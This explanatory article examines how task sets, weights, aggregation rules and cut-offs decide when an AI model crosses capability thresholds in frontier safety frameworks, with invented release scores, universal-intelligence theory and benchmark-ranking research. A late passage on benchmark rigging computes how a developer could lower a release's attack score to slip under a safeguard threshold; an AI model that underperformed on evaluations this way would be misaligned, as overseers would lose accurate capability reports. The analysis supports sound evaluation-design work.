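# How task weighting decides when an AI system crosses a safety threshold

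## Capability thresholds, uneven systems and where weights enter

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a policy requires a new assessment, a new safeguard or a pause. Companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models set thresholds for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. A company's frontier safety framework is the document that links these thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

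Current AI systems outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Whether a system has reached a stated capability level therefore depends partly on how the assessor selects and weights the tasks.

### What crossing a threshold sets off

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds for severe risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and that nine of these frameworks contained capability thresholds. The most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

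When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually has to protect the trained model from more capable thieves and restrict what users can get from it. If the developer cannot do this well enough, most of the frameworks require it to hold back the release, and eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development. The level affects when safeguards are required. In OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches "High" needs them before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

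Crossing a threshold therefore triggers further work more often than a ban. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body, describes an "if-then" structure with two stages. If a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer looks more closely and adds safeguards. The developer then judges whether it may release the model or train it further with those safeguards in place.

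Legislators have begun to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

### Compute thresholds and risk thresholds

Some rules use a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on decimal numbers). A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶. Applying these thresholds doesn't require testing what a model can do, so there are no tasks to weight.

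Compute limits are simple, but training compute is only loosely related to danger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. Better data or a new architecture can make a model more capable without more compute (*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A compute limit can also miss a small, dangerous model while burdening evaluators with large, harmless ones.

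A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the harm itself may be. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

For the misuse of AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one route of attack as

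E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a success causes. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the differences across all routes. Under a rule of this kind the arithmetic supplies the weights. A skill matters as far as it raises N, P or h, and a skill that changes none of them drops out.

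Few of the numbers are known. Koessler and colleagues judged AI risk estimates too unreliable to decide releases by themselves, and the attempt by Anterola and colleagues two years later supports that judgment. Their cyber model starts from worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but most of the other values are their own illustrative guesses. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

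Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by the capability thresholds. In 2024 they observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely this was. Without an estimate of likelihood, a company can't calculate the weights, so somebody has to decide in some other way how much each ability matters.

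### Jagged systems

Researchers call an AI system jagged when its ability, compared with people's, varies widely between tasks. The word goes back to a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and first circulated the results in September 2023. Each consultant first did a task without AI to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

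About half of the consultants did 18 product-development tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The other half had to solve a business case from a spreadsheet and interview notes, which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% found the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 had processed the figures correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and consultants who trusted it reached the same wrong conclusion.

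Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of assignment the "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. Their experiment measured people working with a model rather than the model alone, and its evidence on tasks beyond the frontier comes from a single case.

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, applied the idea to the models and called it "jagged intelligence". His example was a model that could solve complex mathematical problems but answered incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note for the American Dialect Society, that Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, replied with a link to it, and that Karpathy conceded the phrase might have come from there.

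*How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reports that Karpathy also contrasted AI systems with people. In a human brain, Karpathy wrote, knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Weights therefore seldom cause trouble in tests for people, because a somewhat different selection of questions would rank most candidates in much the same way. An examiner can also infer a good deal about a person's other abilities from a handful of questions, but less about a jagged system's.

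AI systems are still uneven, although the examples from 2024 are out of date. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of elementary questions correctly at the first attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, so it shows that such failures persist but gives little evidence of how common they are in ordinary use.

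An average over a jagged system can mislead even when every measurement in it is accurate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who gives each span the same weight gets an average of 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by length is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If safety requires an average below 6 metres, the bridge passes when spans are weighted equally and fails when they are weighted by length.

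Gans then doubles the density of the pylons. The spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In the model, greater scale raises reliability everywhere without evening it out. That result depends on the assumption that new knowledge is added at random, whereas companies look for weak spots and fix them. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects capabilities to remain extremely uneven. Both could be right, if developers fill the old gaps while progress elsewhere opens new ones.

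### Four choices inside a threshold

Anyone who declares that an AI system has or has not reached a level has made four choices, knowingly or not.

The task set consists of the tasks that count. For example, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much-disputed term for AI that broadly matches human ability. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) takes it to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick notes that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. A task outside the set has zero weight, however well or badly the system does it.

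The weights determine how much each remaining task counts. Giving every task the same weight is also a choice, and its effect depends on how finely the assessor divides the work. If an assessor lists bookkeeping as ten small tasks and negotiation as one, equal weights make bookkeeping count ten times as much as negotiation.

The aggregation rule combines the separate results into one, by taking the average, the weakest result, the strongest result, or something between. The right choice depends largely on how the tasks fit together, which Anterola and colleagues work out for cyberattacks. When an attack needs every step to succeed, they multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the success of the earlier ones. When either of two independent ways into a network is enough, the probability of getting in is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If two independent steps have probabilities of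 0.3 and 0.4, their average is 35%, but the attacker succeeds 12% of the time when both are necessary and 58% when either is enough.

The cut-off is the value the combined result must reach. People argue about it most because it looks like the threshold itself, but a cut-off of 60% has no fixed meaning until the other three choices are made.

In symbols, let sᵢ be the system's score on task i, on a scale from 0 (always fails) to 1 (always succeeds). Let wᵢ be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. Let A be the combined result and T the cut-off. If the aggregation rule is an average, then

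A = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

and the system has crossed the threshold when A ≥ T. The crossing date is the date of the first release for which this holds. Under a weakest-result rule A is instead the smallest sᵢ in the task set, and under a strongest-result rule the largest. In both of these cases the size of a weight no longer matters, only whether it is zero.

If a system succeeds at 90% of software repairs and 30% of laboratory fault-finding, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a weighted average, A, of 0.78. Swapping the weights lowers A to 0.42. If the threshold, T, is 0.6, the system crosses it with the first weighting and falls well short with the second. A system that scored 0.7 on both tasks would cross with any weights.

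### Three ways to set the weights

Labour-share weighting weights each task by its share of the hours people work, the wages they earn or the output they produce. Answering customers' emails takes up far more paid time than proving theorems, so it gets far more weight, although few people would call it more impressive. If the measure is hours, wᵢ is the time people spend on task i divided by the time they spend on all tasks in the set.

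Difficulty weighting gives tasks more weight the harder they are, or the longer they take, for skilled people. Finding a software fault that would take an experienced programmer a day counts for more than correcting a misspelled command, even if programmers correct misspellings a hundred times as often. A related measure, the time horizon, uses difficulty as the scale for reporting results. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

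Risk weighting gives each task a weight based on how much success at it would add to severe harm. Working out why a culture of a dangerous virus has failed to grow would have a large weight, and writing a wedding speech would have none. In principle, these weights come from a harm estimate like the one for risk thresholds, but in practice they come mostly from experts' judgement of how an attack or accident might unfold.

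The three weightings can agree about a task. For example, much of the programming at an AI company takes many paid hours, is hard, and could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. The weightings disagree sharply about the emails and the virus culture.

### How the policies state a level

Frameworks mostly describe capability levels in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices, and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "sufficient uplift". A model might explain very well how to obtain materials but give little help when an experiment goes wrong. Whether its help is "meaningful" depends on how the assessor combines the two results, which the phrase does not specify. The assessor therefore weights the tasks in reaching a verdict, but may not write the weights down.

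The wording of some thresholds partly determines how tasks are weighted. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity joins two abilities with "or", so either is enough. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause severe harm, which limits the task set to what the harm requires. The policies of xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, which sets them apart from most others, according to METR. Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave room for different models and contexts while assessment methods are still immature.

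The scores can be as open to interpretation as the weights. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that industry thresholds often don't make clear whether they refer to what the model can do alone or what it can do when used by a particular person. A novice and an expert attacker using the same model would produce different values of sᵢ before any weighting.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges a model's level of risk from reports on its capabilities and safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades such frameworks, asks OpenAI for more detail on the criteria the group will use. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, lists "how to make determinations about when thresholds are crossed" among the open questions in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds.

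## Theory: how weights and aggregation rules move the crossing date

Any procedure a developer uses to judge when a system crosses a threshold includes some arithmetic, which limits how far changing the task weights can move the crossing date. The limits are wide when the system is jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than at others.

### The range that weights can reach

A weighted average of task scores always lies between the lowest score and the highest. If m is the lowest score and M the highest, then m ≤ sᵢ ≤ M for every task i. Multiplying all three parts by the weight wᵢ preserves the inequalities because wᵢ is never negative. Since the weights add up to 1, summing over all tasks gives m ≤ A ≤ M, where A is the weighted average.

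Weights can also produce every value in this range. Suppose an assessor gives a weight of w to the strongest task, 1 − w to the weakest and nothing to the rest. Then

A = m + w(M − m)

which rises steadily from m to M as w goes from 0 to 1. It equals the cut-off T when w = (T − m)/(M − m). If the cut-off lies between the lowest and the highest score, an assessor can therefore make the same system pass or fail by changing only the weights.

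The weights can affect whether a system crosses only if it reaches the cut-off T on some tasks and falls short on others. If scores never fall from one release to the next, the weights can move the crossing date only within the period from the first release that reaches T on at least one task to the first that reaches it on all of them. The more uneven the systems' scores are across tasks, the longer this period lasts.

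### An example with four releases

The following scores and weights are invented. A developer brings out four releases of a model and tests each on four groups of tasks.

| Task group | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | Labour weight | Difficulty weight | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Software | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
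| Laboratory science | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Attacks on hardened computers | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For release 2, the risk weights give a score of 0 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.80. The labour weights give 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.45 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.75, release 2 is therefore above the threshold under the risk weights but below it under the labour weights.

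| Rule | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | First crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest result | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Release 1 |
| Average with risk weights | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | Release 2 |
| Average with difficulty weights | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | Release 3 |
| Average with labour weights | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.83 | Release 4 |
| Weakest result | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | None |

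Release 2 succeeds at 95% of the attacks but only half of the office work. If the threshold is meant to trigger protection against cyberattacks, labour weights delay that protection until two releases after the model has become good at the attacks. Risk weights put the crossing two releases too early if the threshold is meant to mark when AI can do most paid work.

An assessor would have to defend a lopsided weighting to conclude that release 1 has crossed the cut-off or that release 4 has not. Release 1 can cross only if software gets at least three quarters of the weight, because none of its other scores is above 0.60. Release 4 stays below only if laboratory science gets more than half of the weight. At releases 2 and 3, people with ordinary views about which tasks matter can disagree about whether the system has crossed.

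Labour weighting gives the later date here because scores on office work rose slowly. If release 2 had scored 0.95 on office work and 0.50 on attacks, its overall score would have been 0.90 under labour weights and 0.53 under risk weights. Which weighting gives the earlier date depends on whether AI improves sooner at the tasks that occupy most working hours or at the tasks that matter for harm.

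Changing the cut-off also moves the dates. At 0.85, the system crosses at release 3 with risk weights, at release 4 with difficulty weights and not at all with labour weights. An assessor could lower the cut-off for labour weights to 0.55, so that the system would cross at release 2, as it does with risk weights at their original cut-off. This adjustment works only for systems with a similar pattern of strengths. A specialised model that scored 0.95 on software and attacks but 0.30 on the other two groups would reach 0.76 with risk weights, just above their original cut-off, but only 0.44 with labour weights, well below the lowered cut-off.

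### From the weakest result to the strongest

The generalised mean includes the average, the weakest result and the strongest result as special cases. For positive scores and an exponent p other than zero, it is

Aₚ = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … + wₙsₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The weighted power mean with exponent p is the ordinary weighted average when p = 1. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. When p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which suits speeds because the slowest steps of a job take up most of the time.

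A negative exponent makes low scores dominate the sum. For example, 0.3 to the power −2 is 11.1 and 0.8 to the power −2 is 1.6, so with equal weights the low score contributes about seven times as much. A large positive exponent makes high scores dominate. *inequalities means* (2009), a short mathematical note, states that the mean approaches the largest value as the exponent goes to infinity and the smallest as it goes to minus infinity.

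To prove the upper limit, let M be the highest score and w its weight, which must not be zero. For positive p, the sum inside the brackets is at least wMᵖ and at most Mᵖ. Taking the p-th root gives w^(1/p) × M ≤ Aₚ ≤ M. As p grows, w^(1/p) approaches 1, so Aₚ approaches M. The same argument applied to the reciprocals of the scores gives the lower limit.

For fixed scores and weights, raising the exponent p raises the aggregate score unless all the scores that carry weight are equal. A higher exponent can therefore make the crossing date earlier but never later. With a weight of 0.25 on each of the four task groups, changing the exponent alone moves the date across the whole range.

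| Exponent p | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 | First crossing at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (weakest result) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | None |
| −2 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 | Release 4 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 | Release 3 |
| 1 (average) | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Release 3 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | Release 2 |
| Infinity (strongest result) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Release 1 |

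The exponent p sets how far strength at one task makes up for weakness at another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and so favours exponents below 1. With a very low exponent, however, the result hardly moves until the weakest area improves. Fourati therefore averages the generalised mean over all exponents from −1 to 1, which cut a published score for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. Fourati also sets a minimum score of one millionth in every area, because a single zero would otherwise make the generalised mean zero whenever p is zero or negative.

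That reasoning applies to generality. A safety threshold may need a high exponent instead, because a model that can do severe damage with one ability is dangerous even if it is weak elsewhere.

Some combinations of tasks fall outside the generalised mean. In the cyberattack calculations of Anterola and colleagues, the success rate can fall below that of the weakest step when an attack needs every step, and rise above that of the strongest when any one step is enough. A weighted average or other generalised mean always stays between the weakest and strongest results. Requiring every step can therefore be stricter than the weakest-result rule. If an attack required one success from each of the four task groups, and the steps were independent, release 4 would complete it 54% of the time (0.80 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.98), although its weakest score is 0.70.

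### Weights hidden in units and duplicates

An assessor can change the weights unintentionally by changing the scale used to measure task length. Suppose three tasks take skilled people 2, 8 and 128 hours, and a system scores 0.95, 0.85 and 0.35 on them. Weights proportional to hours give the longest task 93% of the total weight, and the weighted average, A, is 0.39. Weights proportional to the logarithm of the hours give it 64%, and A is 0.54. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system crosses the threshold only with the logarithmic weights.

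Logarithmic weights also depend on the unit of time. Changing from hours to minutes multiplies every length by 60, which doesn't affect weights proportional to time. But it adds the same amount to every logarithm, which makes logarithmic weights more equal. In the example, weights proportional to log minutes raise A to 0.65. An assessor who uses logarithmic weights therefore has to state the unit.

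Units also matter when the score is a length of time. A system might have a time horizon of 1 hour in office work and 16 hours in software. The arithmetic mean is 8.5 hours, which crosses a threshold of one eight-hour working day, but the geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back, is only 4 hours. Doubling the software horizon raises the arithmetic mean by 8 hours, while doubling the office horizon raises it by half an hour. Either doubling has the same effect on the geometric mean.

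Near-duplicate tasks also add weight, so they can move the crossing date without any change to the model. With equal weights, release 2 in the invented example averages 0.71 and stays below the threshold. If the assessor adds a second, almost identical set of attacks and the model again scores 0.95, the average of the five groups is 0.76 and the release crosses the threshold. Adding two near-copies of the laboratory tasks instead would delay the crossing from release 3 to release 4.

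Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, look for a method that prevents this. The assessor places the tasks in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and a function assigns weights based on their positions. Their function must give every task some weight, tasks in symmetrical positions equal weights, and close neighbours nearly equal weights. Small changes to the tasks must change the weights only slightly, and adding a near-copy of a task must affect only the weights of tasks near it.

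Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the stricter requirement that a cluster of near-copies always share exactly the weight that a single task would have had, because it can give different weights to practically identical sets of tasks. Suppose one task is far away from three tasks that lie close together. Under the strict requirement, the distant task gets half of the weight and the cluster gets the other half. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, that pair counts as one task, so the third gets a quarter and the pair get an eighth each. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. As the cluster shrinks, the two arrangements become practically the same, but the weights stay different. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that weighting functions with the remaining properties exist in ordinary (Euclidean) space.

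For a capability threshold, the method can stop an assessor from adding weight accidentally or covertly. It can't supply the weights that a threshold needs, because it depends only on how similar the tasks are, and two different tasks may contribute very unequally to harm. The assessor also still has to decide what counts as similar. The rule that every task gets some weight conflicts with risk weighting, which gives harmless tasks none.

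### Universal intelligence

One way to avoid arguing over which tasks to include is to include every task a computer can describe. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes such a measure. It formalizes each part of an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a program or a person. It takes actions in an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or a job, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards define the goal. Legg and Hutter require the total reward in any environment to be at most 1. They write V for an agent's expected total reward in an environment, so V corresponds to the score sᵢ.

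There are infinitely many computable environments, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore counts 1,024 times less than one that takes 10.

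Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many hypotheses fit what it has observed. Legg and Hutter regard preferring the simpler ones as part of intelligent behaviour, so they choose weights that on average reward an agent for doing so. They illustrate this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A complicated polynomial fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but the correct answer on an intelligence test is 10.

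Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment can have an intricate structure but be very easy, because it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Universal intelligence therefore does not weight environments by difficulty, and it tends to favour broad competence at simple things. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

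*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. The objection is stronger for safety thresholds because a developer setting one wants to know which abilities would lead to harm, whereas Occam's razor may be a good guide to which environment an agent is probably in. A long laboratory procedure for growing a virus takes many bits to describe, so it would have almost no weight in Υ.

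Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition, not a practical test. No program can compute K for every environment, which makes a working test hard to build, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. One approach Legg and Hutter suggest is to generate environments as random programs, test the agent in a sample of them and weight the results by program length. The definition shows that a precise weighting over an infinite task set is possible, but it leaves open whether that weighting is the right one.

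### How the reference machine changes the result

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the definition of K, the role of the language is played by a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the one they use the reference machine. Changing it changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other.

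A difference of 10 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024, because the number of bits is an exponent in the weight. For many other purposes a fixed number of bits is harmless, because it is negligible beside the length of a long program. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change which of two agents comes out as more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

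Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be without such a restriction. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with weights of this kind. By construction, AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if it uses the same weights as the measure.

The proofs scale any permissible set of weights down to a small fraction ε of the total and give the remaining 1 − ε to one chosen environment. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new set is permissible too, and a suitable reference machine produces it.

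Leike and Hutter then construct an environment in which the first action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI's intelligence is at most ε, and an agent that starts with a different action gets at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, AIXI, the best agent under the old weights, scores at most 0.001 under the new ones.

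Leike and Hutter also prove the reverse, that for any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, some set of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the highest attainable. Their construction uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour and gives no reward once it departs. They conclude that universal intelligence is relative to the choice of machine.

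Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but excluding such machines requires a definition of a natural one, and nobody had found a satisfactory definition when they wrote. An earlier attempt ranked machines by how easily they could imitate one another, but it failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal allows only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, but somebody then has to choose the standard machine, which raises the same problem.

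The theorem is an extreme case of the range result for weighted averages. The set of all computable environments includes some that always give a reward of 0 and some that always give 1. Every agent's lowest score is therefore 0 and its highest is 1, so the choice of weights can decide whether it crosses any cut-off in between. Leike and Hutter's proof shows that assessors applying a threshold still have to choose weights, however large and abstract the task set is. It doesn't show that reasonable assessors would disagree that widely, because the range in a real test is usually narrower and an assessor who put 99.9% of the weight on a single task would have to explain it.

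### Tasks as voters

Research on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, gives a better idea of how much weights matter for real test results. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) analyse benchmarks with social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates.

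Some benchmarks average the scores. Others use only the ranking of the models on each task, and often order them by mean win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model beats another model on a task. For benchmarks based on rankings, Zhang and Hardt apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no method can handle every possible pattern of rankings and also meet these conditions:

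- no single task always determines the outcome;
- if every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does so too;
- the order of two models doesn't depend on how any third model performs.

Mean win rate violates the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, two of which tie for first place with ten wins each. They then add a fourth model without changing the order of the original three on any task. The new model loses to one leader on all nine tasks but beats the other on some, which breaks the tie.

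Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to a capability threshold, because the threshold is a fixed cut-off that doesn't depend on how other models score. The theorem would become relevant if a policy defined a level by a model's place in a ranking.

Zhang and Hardt's second analysis concerns averages, and bears more closely on weights. They replace some of the correct answers to a task with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's score becomes

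s′ = αs + (1 − α)c

where c is the score that random answers would give, which is the same for every model. Because c doesn't affect the comparison, the models end up in the same order as if the task had a weight of α. Adding noise to different tasks in different amounts therefore amounts to reweighting the benchmark.

They searched seven benchmarks for the amounts of noise that would most change the overall ranking. Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the search reversed the order of 54% of pairs and moved one model by 86% of the length of the table. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests whose tasks are more alike, 12% of pairs reversed order. Across the benchmarks, the more the tasks differed in which models did best, the more the ranking depended on the weights (correlation 0.96).

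These are deliberate worst cases, in which some tasks could have a hundred times the weight of others. A milder test by Zhang and Hardt is more informative about ordinary disagreement about weights. They kept at least half of the answers in each task intact, so that no task could count for more than twice as much as another. The search still reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model by 45 places.

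Benchmarks rank models differently even without an adversary. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, compares 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. It reports an average agreement between two benchmarks of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks order roughly one pair of models in four differently. The paper's remedy is to give every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it, which brings the rankings closer together. This compares what the models could do after such training, which may be what a safety assessor wants to know, since a determined user could also train a model for a task.

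A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable crossing date. In the invented example, each release is better than the one before on all four groups of tasks. Every weighting therefore puts the releases in the same order, and by Zhang and Hardt's measure the tasks don't disagree at all. Yet the crossing date varies from release 1 to never, depending on the weights. Crossing a threshold depends on the level of a release's score, and models can share the same strengths and weaknesses, so changing the weights can raise or lower all their scores together.

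Noise in a test's answer key can also delay a crossing without changing how models rank. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model with a score of 0.90 would drop to 0.70 if half of the answer key were replaced with random answers. All the models would keep their order, but this one would fall below a cut-off of 0.75.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible pattern of rankings, but real results may be more orderly. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines this on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Here the voters are measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and length of answer. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote produces no winner. Gordienko and colleagues could construct such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

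They also prove that the cycles disappear under certain conditions. One is that the models can be put in an order where, on each measure, a single model ranks highest and the others rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. This held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. An assessor who finds such an order can combine the measures by majority vote without contradictions. The result is about rankings, so it doesn't help an assessor choose a cut-off.

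The aggregation rule also affects how easily a developer can manipulate the outcome. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a leaderboard, assuming that training on a task makes the model the best at it. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed 13 tasks if the leaderboard used the average and 22 if it used mean win rate. On MMLU, the figures were 16 and 44.5 of the 57 subjects. This is probably because a very large gain on one task can make up for several deficits in an average, whereas a win counts the same whatever the margin.

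A safety threshold may reverse this incentive, because a developer that wants to avoid new safeguards benefits from a low score. Gordienko and colleagues don't model this, but the invented example illustrates it. At release 2, lowering the score on attacks from 0.95 to 0.86 is enough to bring the risk-weighted average below 0.75. Under the strongest-result rule, the developer would have to lower the scores on both software and attacks to below 0.75. With labour weights at release 4, a score of zero on attacks would lower the average only from 0.83 to 0.81, so the model would still cross the threshold.

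## What definitions of AGI count, and what re-scoring them shows

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) set a threshold for overall AI ability, whereas most thresholds in safety frameworks concern one dangerous ability. Most definitions compare AI with people, but they differ on which people and which tasks. Some have determined who owns technology and who pays whom.

### OpenAI's Charter

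OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On a plain reading, "work" includes physical jobs such as nursing and bricklaying. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as AI doing "cognitive tasks" as well as or better than a human. The paraphrase removes physical work from the task set and lowers the standard from outperforming humans to matching them.

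"Most" presumably means more than half, but the Charter doesn't specify whether to count tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has ten tasks, and an AI system outperforms people at six of them, which take up 40% of working hours and earn 55% of wages. The system then outperforms people at most work by number of tasks and by wages, but not by hours. If the other four tasks are all physical and the assessor excludes physical work, the system outperforms people at all the remaining work by all three measures.

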